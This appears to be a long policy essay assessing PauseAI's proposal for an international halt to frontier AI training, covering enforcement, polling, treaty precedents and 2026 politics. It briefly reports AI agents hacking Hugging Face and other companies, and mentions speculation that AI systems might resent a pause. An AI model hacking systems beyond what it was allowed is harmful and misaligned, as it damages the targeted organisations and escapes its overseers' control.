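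Karnofsky thought an American law against training beyond the frontier would probably be good, even with weak enforcement and no foreign partners, if it lasted until scientists could put a convincing limit on the risk. It would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it, enforcement was patchy, and chips and algorithms kept improving. He held both views with little confidence. By his reasoning, the immediate national pause that PauseAI asked for in 2024 and 2025 could help if Congress passed it with broad support, but could backfire if a president ordered it alone.

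The policy writer Anton Leicht is more pessimistic. In *Press Play To Continue*, the post that *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* responds to, he argues that politicians would adopt the popular part of a pause, stopping AI at home, and leave out the difficult parts, such as an international agreement and limits on what companies do internally. In his view, campaigners worried about extinction from AI would have enough influence to make the idea popular but not enough to shape the law.

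His critic replies that American security officials would oppose a unilateral pause, so the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht finds this implausible because the movement would have to be strong enough to get a pause through Congress, and the officials strong enough to delay it for months or years but not to kill it. Leicht's argument is stronger, though he may be too pessimistic about what bills leave out. A commenter noted that the data center moratorium proposed by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would also ban exports of advanced American AI chips to countries without similar protections.

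The most promising answer to Leicht is to make a national pause conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a conditional pause for companies, in which one laboratory stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and products, and starts again if nobody follows. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes something similar for the United States. The country would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

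A fallback like this caps the damage. If the American lead is eight months, a three-month pause that fails to bring China in would use up three of them, while an unconditional pause would use up all eight and then leave China ahead. The weakness, as Irving points out, is that somebody must decide whether the other side has really refused, and companies do not usually act on such ambiguous evidence.

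PauseAI's answer to these risks is a treaty with strong enforcement, which solves the problem if governments sign it. If they settle for a compromise, PauseAI offers only to be "consistent and clear in our communications about what we want", which won't prevent legislators from deleting a clause. A fallback like Lifland's would protect against this better, but it doesn't fit PauseAI's demand for a halt that lasts until AI is safe. Da Rui and Fournes avoid the problem by never asking for a unilateral pause, though they can't control what politicians take from their campaign.

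PauseAI's page considers the objection that a pause might give less careful companies time to catch up with OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which were founded by people worried about AI risk. PauseAI agrees that this would be a fair concern about a pause of fixed length, but says a pause that ends only when developers can prove AI safe would not let careless companies build anything dangerous. The concern would still be fair if a compromise ended the pause on a set date.

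Even if everyone obeyed the treaty, AI would keep improving, because the treaty could not stop all progress in software. In a comment on *Is Pausing AI Possible?* (2024), one reader estimated that a strictly enforced limit on training compute would only make AI progress two to four times slower, and argued that calling any such policy a pause would be misleading. A fourfold slowdown would still be useful, since it would turn three years of preparation into twelve, but people who expected a complete stop might feel cheated and abandon the treaty.

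### Secret projects

Belrose expected a pause to drive some research underground. Illegal laboratories in the countries that paused could rent computing power abroad, and would presumably care less about safety than the companies they replaced. Alexander, who supports some kinds of pause, also takes cheating seriously. In his imaginary dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a mutual pause grows tired of an opponent who keeps objecting to a unilateral one. The supporter would much rather discuss whether China might agree to a pause and then secretly break the agreement.

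PauseAI replies that governments can track chip sales, that friendly countries control the supply chain, and that a ban would remove the business case for illegal work. It also claims that private groups could not secretly train an artificial general intelligence (AGI) until at least a decade after the big companies could.

That last claim holds for a decade only if the treaty also slows algorithmic progress, which is the least developed part of PauseAI's proposal. Suppose the first AGI would cost a big company $1 billion to train. If chips improved at the rate Belrose gives, the same run would cost about $60 million ten years later, which is still too much for most criminals. If better algorithms also halved the necessary compute every year, the cost would fall another 1,024-fold, to about $60,000.

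Governments have more money than companies, and they don't need customers. In the comments on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), one supporter of a pause guessed that the chips governments can track outnumber the untraceable ones by about 100 to 1. The estimates in *How to Catch a GPU* suggest a ratio closer to 20 to 1. By either figure, a secret project would have a small share of the world's computing power.

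In an open race, a project with a twentieth of the world's chips would fall far behind. During a pause, the legal frontier stands still, so a slow project can eventually overtake it and face no rival of similar strength. This is the best reason to fear cheating, and the danger grows as the pause gets longer. But a secret project would have to do without published research, hire from a small pool and hope that nobody talked. If other governments found out early enough, they could punish it or resume their own work. PauseAI is probably right that a treaty with inspections would make successful cheating rare for some years. A compromise that left out the inspections would remove most of this reassurance.

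Belrose also objects to a pause that works, because she thinks the global institutions needed to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. PauseAI can't answer this by pointing to the full treaty, since her objection is to the full treaty itself.

Alexander called the fear of a world dictatorship silly. He argued that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or obey them, and that voters who dislike AI would turn against a ban that interfered with their laptops. David Manheim, who supported a moratorium in the 2023 debate, said that no treaty had led to global tyranny. Inspectors have controlled nuclear material for decades without that result.

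Large data centers are about as easy to supervise as nuclear plants, but laptops are harder to supervise. Alexander thought that once people could train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, governments would have to restrict ever weaker machines or accept that somebody would build it. By his estimate, drastic limits on computing might delay AI from 2040 to 2070 at most. Belrose's objection is therefore weak against a ten-year pause and stronger against one meant to last as long as it takes.

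### Safety research without new models

Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they build it, watch it fail and fix it. Belrose argued that a pause would disrupt this process by forcing safety researchers to work with GPT-4 or weaker models. She thought researchers had faced the same problem before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. With no general AI to study, they mostly did theory, which in her view taught them little and spread misleading ideas. Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that the theorists had got some things right, including the rough direction of later research.

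Her point has less force now than in 2023. The treaty would ban training but allow companies to keep using existing models, so researchers could still study today's models, which are far stronger than GPT-4. Karnofsky already thought in 2023 that people could learn a huge amount from the models of the time. But studying a model often means retraining it. The best-known safety method, for example, adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. PauseAI's proposal leaves open whether the compute from the original training counts towards the limit. If it does, researchers could observe the strongest models but not retrain them.

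PauseAI replies that the agency could approve training runs for bigger systems if it was sure they were safe. This is circular, because researchers want the bigger systems so they can learn how to make them safe. They would learn little about stronger systems from models below the limit, and nobody can yet give the guarantee that PauseAI requires for models above it.

Karnofsky's ideal pause deals with this better. Development would advance a little whenever people could show that the next step carried negligible risk, and then stop again. He thought the process might take decades. PauseAI could have the agency allow slightly larger training runs in secure facilities, without releasing the models, but PauseAI would have to accept a small risk, whereas it now asks for a guarantee of safety.

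How much researchers lose by waiting depends on whether a method that makes one model safe also works on the next. A commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* argued that if it does not, people are in terrible trouble with or without a pause, but that if it does, a pause helps because researchers can work on the same model for longer without pressure to release a new one. The commenter did not know whether several years of experiments on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would have produced a way to prevent the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Safety methods probably carry over to slightly stronger models and gradually stop working as the gap grows. That would favour small increases in capability, with long pauses between them, over both a race and a complete halt.

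The post itself makes the more unusual argument that a pause would put people and AI systems on opposite sides, when they could be solving the problem together. Its author went into a conversation with a researcher at Anima Labs as an advocate of pausing and came out "more wary". The argument assumes that AI systems would care about a pause and hold it against people, which is very speculative. The less speculative part of the case is that stronger AI might speed up safety research. Lifland has considered AI companies' plans to use it this way, and still does not think people are just a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence.

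### Pausing now or when the danger is clear

If safety research needs strong models, the best time to pause might be just before AI becomes dangerous. Some participants in the 2023 debate favoured such a "surgical" pause. Alexander gave the example of a country that is about to build dangerous AI and is two years ahead of its rival. It should pause for just under two years, to get the most research time without losing its lead. But perhaps nobody would know when AI was about to become dangerous or how large the lead was.

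Under the Existential Risk Observatory's conditional treaty, public AI safety institutes would decide when a pause is needed. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the Observatory proposes that the institutes set a compute threshold and test every model above it, civilian or military, at intervals during its development. They could also require developers to show that the risk stays below a numerical limit, as the nuclear industry does. The American nuclear regulator's goal is less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to stop its development. Barten, who called for an immediate pause with Meindertsma in 2023, helped propose this milder plan.

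A conditional treaty avoids several objections to a pause. No overhang builds up before the pause, researchers keep getting new models, and the public keeps getting the benefits. Inspectors would already be in place when governments needed them. But the plan depends on the institutes noticing the danger in time, and even according to its own paper, tests cannot yet certify a model as safe. The institutes would also have to announce their finding while a very valuable model was half finished and its developer was disputing every test.

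PauseAI thinks the risk is already high enough to justify stopping. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice that people facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it will be the earliest one possible. Taken literally, this advice would also have justified a pause ten years ago, so it can't settle whether to pause now without an estimate of how likely the early deadline is.

PauseAI's better argument is that an early pause can help even if some AI development continues. Suppose a pause slows AI to a quarter of its normal speed, and dangerous AI is a year away at full speed. Pausing now would give people four years to prepare, while waiting until the danger was three months away would give them only one year. An imperfect pause therefore has to start earlier than a perfect one. This is one of the few points on which PauseAI's case gets stronger if governments agree to a weaker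 pause.

The two sides also need many of the same tools. In *Building the Pause Button*, PauseAI rejects the view that it is too early to pause, but adds that the means to do so don't exist yet and that people should start working out how to build them. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require the two governments to trust each other. Governments that disagree about timing could still start tracking chips and training inspectors.

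AI companies have begun to suggest slowing down instead of pausing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing extremely fast since the summer and that developers must slow the pace (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). But he considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

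Lifland's group estimates that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that this kind of slowdown would delay AI far less than a pause would. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he thinks the driver has to stop (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

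### A pause that never ends

A pause could also cause deaths by delaying medical advances. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

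Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If a superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

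PauseAI wants to delay superintelligence, not necessarily prevent it, so Bostrom's results on timing matter more. In his model the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily, because a short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves. He favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

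At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the people now alive die each year. If a successful launch would give everyone still alive a very long life, a delay is worth it for people alive today only if it reduces the risk by enough to make up for those deaths. The table applies this rough calculation to three risk estimates that PauseAI cites, treating each as the risk of launching now.

| Risk of disaster if launched now | Risk must fall below this after a 1-year delay | Risk must fall below this after a 10-year delay |
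|---|---|---|
| 5% (median of AI researchers) | 4.3% | No reduction is enough |
| 14% (mean of AI researchers) | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| 30% (average of safety researchers) | 29.5% | 24.5% |

If the risk is 5%, a pause longer than about seven years would not be worth it, even if it removed the risk completely. If the risk is 30%, a ten-year pause would be worth it even if it cut the risk by only a fifth. A short pause is easy to defend on any of these estimates. Justifying a pause of several decades takes either a high estimate of the risk or a reason to count future people as well as those alive today.

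Extinction would also prevent the lives of everybody who might be born later, which is a good reason to count future generations. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when the delay lowers the risk. His new paper deliberately leaves future generations out. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply to a critic describes its approach as one possible part of a fuller moral view, not the correct view. The critic feared that people would quote the conclusion without that caveat. Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent".

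The calculation also assumes that people get nothing from AI during the pause. PauseAI would keep existing models and most narrow ones legal, and some of the medical progress Bostrom hopes for could come from them. How much is uncertain, but any such progress would make the losses from waiting smaller than the table shows.

A pause might never end. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to temporary bans that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, and to regulators so strict that American companies almost stopped building nuclear plants for decades. Other moratoriums ended. Biologists stopped certain DNA experiments in 1974 and soon resumed them under safety rules, and the American government's 2014 halt to funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous lasted about three years. Researchers in those cases badly wanted to continue, whereas few people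 wanted to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a pause is unlikely to last extremely long, because people probably won't forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She is probably right that a pause wouldn't last forever, but a shorter one could still be costly. At the current death rate, about a fifth of the people alive today would die during a 30-year pause.

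Alexander raised the danger of going without AI, which neither Grace's argument nor the table covers. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was a more than 50% chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century, most likely from engineered diseases. He concluded that short, carefully designed pauses were worth having but that giving up AI altogether was not. His 50% is a guess, and a much lower figure would change the conclusion.

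PauseAI proposes to prevent an endless pause by setting clear conditions for resuming, but it has not yet chosen among its own standards, and the strictest might be impossible to meet. A compromise would probably reduce this risk, because legislators are likely to prefer an expiry date or a condition they can meet themselves, such as setting up a regulator. The pause would then be much less likely to last forever, but much more likely to end before anyone knew how to build safe AI, with the hardware overhang still in place.

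## Would governments agree to it?

PauseAI's case that governments could agree to a pause starts from two facts: most Americans tell pollsters they support one, and governments have banned dangerous technologies before. These facts support its conclusion less strongly than PauseAI suggests.

### What the polls asked

PauseAI writes on its feasibility page that "almost 70%" of people support a pause, and it has also given a range of 64% to 69%. The 69% comes from YouGov (2023), a poll of 20,810 American adults taken on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the Future of Life Institute's letter. YouGov first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they supported or opposed pausing "some kinds of AI development" for six months. Of those polled, 41% strongly supported the pause, 28% moderately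 supported it, 13% opposed it and 18% did not know.

The 64% is harder to trace. The closest match is a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, in which 64% of American adults thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is provably safe, or ever. Because the question was about superintelligence, the result is weak evidence of support for halting today's training.

YouGov found 69% support among 20,810 people, a sample large enough that chance would move the result by less than one percentage point. Wording had a much larger effect, with support at 58% to 61% when YouGov phrased the question differently. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults in 2023 and found 51% in favour and 25% against. It attributed the lower support partly to its more neutral question. The question that produced YouGov's 69% mentioned a thousand worried technology leaders,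 which probably explains some of the difference.

More recent polls are close to the YouGov figure. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of American adults were in favour and 16% against. Common Dreams reported that 68% of likely voters supported Sanders and Casar's bill in a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress.

| Pollster | Date | Sample | The pause in question | Support |
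|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Six months, on "some kinds" of AI development | 69% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2023 | 2,444 US adults | A pause on AI research | 51% |
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Temporary, on AI that outperforms people at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Temporary, on advanced AI, until safety rules exist, plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% |

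None of these people were asked about PauseAI's pause, which could last for decades and would ban even new models only slightly better than GPT-4. Three of the four questions described a pause that ends after six months or once the government has written some rules. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which drew on 28 surveys, concluded that most Americans supported a pause on some AI development but did not support a ban on AI. All four polls are American, and the treaty needs China to join too.

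### From opinions to votes

People can tell a pollster they support a pause without making it a priority. AI Impacts found that fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue in 2023, and that they worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. That figure is three years old and has probably risen. Issues that rank low can also still influence politicians. Only about 0.5% of Americans name Medicare or Social Security as their top concern, yet few politicians would dare to cut either. But millions of voters would immediately notice a smaller pension, and nobody would notice the absence of a pause in the same way.

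A small group of people who choose their candidate based on support for an AI pause can matter more in an election than a large majority who agree with a pause. Suppose 50,000 people vote in a constituency. At 68% support, 34,000 of them would tell a pollster that they want a pause. Suppose only 1% of the voters, or 500 people, choose their candidate on this issue. If those 500 switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 1,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close race.

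The American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is a useful comparison because it also called for a mutual, verifiable halt. Polls regularly found support of about 70% or more, and in June 1982 around a million people marched for disarmament in New York. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983. The next year Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. The superpowers never agreed to a freeze, though some historians think the movement pushed Reagan towards the missile treaty he signed in 1987.

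Warning people about extinction may also be a poor way to get them to act. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act on them. Human extinction came last, with 14 points out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

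### Three precedents

PauseAI's feasibility page lists eight precedents. Three of them show how much depends on who profits from the thing being banned.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful precedent. It phased out CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. A few chemical companies made most CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, got only about 2% of its revenue from them and expected to sell the substitutes. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch.

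Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but scientists can check those reports by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, although members were declaring almost no production. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, where factories were using CFC-11 to make foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

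The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would carry over well to AI, because a treaty could deny chips to countries that refuse to join. Its other advantages would not, because AI companies have no substitute they expect to sell in place of frontier models, and atmospheric monitoring can't detect a secret training run. PauseAI also slightly overstates the protocol's success by crediting it with a 99% fall in emissions. Production and use fell by about that much, but emissions have fallen less because old foam and refrigerators still leak.

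The Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to what PauseAI wants in one respect, since nuclear weapons are valuable to the governments that give them up. Members without the weapons got help with civil nuclear power and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and many already had a powerful ally to protect them. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them now, so PauseAI is right that the treaty and the agreements around it have probably achieved a lot. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

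Inspectors caught North Korea making a false declaration long before it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1992 it told them that it had separated plutonium only once, but their samples showed that it had done so several times. Nuclear material retains evidence of how it was processed, but AI chips will not keep a record of how they were used unless manufacturers build in that ability.

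A more serious difference is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five leading nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a pause would restrict the leading AI powers most. PauseAI also credits nuclear agreements with the fall in arsenals since the 1990s. Most of that fall came from deals between Washington and Moscow, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026. Each side had thousands of warheads and could give up many without becoming less safe. Governments racing to build AI think the next model could give them a large advantage, so they have more to lose by stopping.

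In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration calling on governments to ban human cloning. PauseAI points out that about 60 countries have banned it fully or partly and that there is no verified case of a cloned person. It infers that many national bans might be enough without a treaty.

The UN declaration deserves little of the credit. Germany had banned human cloning in 1990 and Britain in 2001, and the Council of Europe had opened a binding agreement against it in 1998. The declaration followed a failed attempt at a worldwide treaty. Almost every government wanted to ban cloning babies, but the United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research. The General Assembly settled for a non-binding text, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with Britain and China voting against it. A pause treaty could fail the same way if some governments insisted on adding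 copyright rules or limits on algorithms.

Cloning a person also brings almost no profit, and no government feared falling behind in it. Nobody inspects clinics for clones, so the ban works mainly because few people want to break it. A shared norm did not stop a scientist who wanted to do something similar. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that gene-edited twins had already been born in China. Da Rui and Fournes accept that AI differs from cloning. They write that countries stopped cloning without much public pressure, but that a pause on AI will need it because the incentives to build AI are so strong.

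The abolition of slavery, which PauseAI's page mentions, is a better example of governments overriding big economic interests. It took decades of campaigning and, in the United States, a civil war.

### How PauseAI hopes to change politicians' minds

Da Rui and Fournes think PauseAI can help meet three of their five conditions for a pause: a public mandate, political will in several major powers, and readiness for a crisis.

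Da Rui and Fournes argue that a public mandate would make it safer for politicians to back a pause. Fournes used to work in finance, where fund managers who lose money keep their clients only if everybody else lost money too. Similarly, a politician who backs a pause early and turns out to be wrong has nobody to share the blame, so a visible movement makes the position safer to hold. They also draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that movements impress leaders by seeming worthy, united, numerous and committed. Voters' letters don't have to be eloquent, because policy experts make the argument and the letters show that people care enough to write.

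PauseAI's email tool lets supporters write to a politician in under a minute, so an email sent with it is weaker evidence of how somebody will vote than a letter that took an evening to write.

The evidence for the theory is mostly anecdotal. When the European lawmaker Saskia Bricmont asked PauseAI for more public support, she may have been declining politely. An Australian volunteer commented on the post that a politician's staff had never heard from a constituent about AI, and that one letter from a volunteer in Tasmania had led to the offer of a meeting. If politicians hear so little about AI, a few dozen letters might get their attention, though it is much easier to get a meeting than a vote.

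One result of PauseAI's Brussels conference suggests that lawmakers may consider restricting AI development even without a mass movement behind them. Da Rui and Fournes report that the conference led Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest conditional restrictions on development above certain capability thresholds.

A commenter from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, gave a larger counterexample, the American government's 2026 ban on Anthropic's Fable model, which no visible public campaign had demanded. PauseAI replied that it had never meant that politicians act only under public pressure. It argued that a lasting international pause needs public pressure to counter the interests of a powerful industry, and that the next president can quickly lift a ban that one president imposes overnight. This reply is fair but narrows the claim,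 as public pressure may matter more for making a pause last than for starting one.

Other commenters doubted that PauseAI works in the right places. One, who otherwise liked its strategy, had not donated because PauseAI does not operate in the United States or China. This commenter guessed that a treaty is three times as likely if American rather than Australian policymakers push for it, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers answered that their country has good relations with Washington and trades heavily with China, and that proposals from countries outside the US-China rivalry are less likely to look like surrender. PauseAI still has no organised presence in Asia. In the United States it relies on PauseAI US, which it does not control, and another commenter argued that the public will never tell the two organisations apart.

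PauseAI's reputation also affects expert agreement, one of the conditions it leaves to others. PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* cites a 2022 survey in which only 18% of AI researchers thought the problem of controlling AI was unimportant, but researchers can think the problem matters without supporting a pause. The CeSIA commenter asked why the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence had won far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Fournes blamed money, since the institute spent $17 million in 2024, at least 28 times what PauseAI has spent in its whole existence. He also said that experts such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle.

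Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that supporters of a movement commit themselves to specific demands and can feel betrayed when those change, while good AI policy has to keep changing. PauseAI sees a fixed demand as an advantage because it is harder for companies or politicians to twist. Its experience so far supports both sides, because the slogan has survived since 2023 but the threshold has hardly moved while models have gone far past it.

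The movement's focus may also shift away from extinction unintentionally. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. An attendee of PauseAI's London march in February 2026 wrote that its speaker had not mentioned extinction. The Social Change Lab's trial suggests that this approach may help recruitment, and PauseAI's second international campaign in 2026 opened with jobs for a similar reason. But a person who joins because of jobs might be content with better unemployment pay, and would then have no reason to support a worldwide halt.

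### The test of autumn 2026

The last of the five conditions is readiness for a sudden surge of public concern, which can change policy quickly. German opposition to nuclear power rose from 31% to 73% in the year after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 at great expense.

According to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British group over a few days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by 2030. The group's director, Joseph Miller, recalled that only two people had come to its first protest in 2023.

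On 21 November the group marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, put the turnout in the hundreds (*İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, 2026). The Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS reported about a thousand (*Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*), as did Mills (*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, 2026), who added that PauseAI called it its largest rally yet. The two counts may describe the same crowd, since 900 people would fit both. A thousand marchers would be about three times the 300 that PauseAI claimed for February, but if 20,000 or more people signed up in September, at most about one in 20 of them marched.

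Two weeks later, on 5 December, hundreds more people gathered outside the BBC, LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reported. Extinction Rebellion, an environmental group, and Pull The Plug UK organised the march to demand state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. If a large movement against AI appears, PauseAI may not lead it.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the crowds stay small partly because only so many people will rally to demand that company chiefs promise to pause if everyone else does. In the United States, a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join a planned march on Washington against superintelligence, according to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post by an AI safety supporter urging others to sign up.

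### Washington, Beijing and the money

Neither of the two governments whose consent matters most has offered to accept a binding limit on training. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A year later Trump was still citing the American lead as a reason to race. The Fable ban shows that his administration will restrict a particular model when it wants to, but restricting an American company is very different from letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

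China talks more about international rules. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and that year an official safety framework added loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction to its list of risks. Da Rui and Fournes also note that leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, have signed international warnings about catastrophic risk. This makes talks more plausible than they would seem if China is portrayed as a reckless rival. But the proposed organisation would mostly share AI and coordinate rules, and would not halt training. In mid-2026 Beijing was also reportedly preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres.

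The United States and China have agreed on one small limit. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding, and it was easy to reach because neither side wanted to give AI that control.

Commercial investment makes it harder to agree on a limit as broad as a pause. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of combined capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. That money would not be wasted under a pause, because their data centres could still run existing models, but many investors are paying for growth that depends on better ones. On its feasibility page, PauseAI still claims that few companies could lobby against a pause. That was doubtful even when PauseAI wrote it, because the number of organisations lobbying on AI in the United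 States had already nearly tripled in 2023, from 158 to 451. Da Rui and Fournes no longer make this claim. They warn that the industry is already influencing policymakers, and that it will be harder to restrain the longer governments depend on its systems.

Companies have also become less willing to promise a pause of their own. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models, though it has publicly said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. This is what one would expect if PauseAI's argument for a treaty is right, since a company may welcome a pause for everyone but be unwilling to pause alone. It also means governments can no longer count on companies to stop first.

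Da Rui and Fournes think a treaty needs one government with enough standing to convene the talks, as Britain had in 2023. Germany could be that government. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier spoke about setting limits to AI at Peking University on 29 October, and PauseAI Deutschland credits him with raising the subject directly with Xi. The group has been in contact with more than 100 of the 630 parliamentary offices in the Bundestag since January, and 153 professors, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, have signed its appeal for a safety agreement. None of this commits Germany to a pause. The declaration that Merz signed in September is about controlling frontier AI, and the supervisor that Wildberger proposed could inspect training runs without stopping any.
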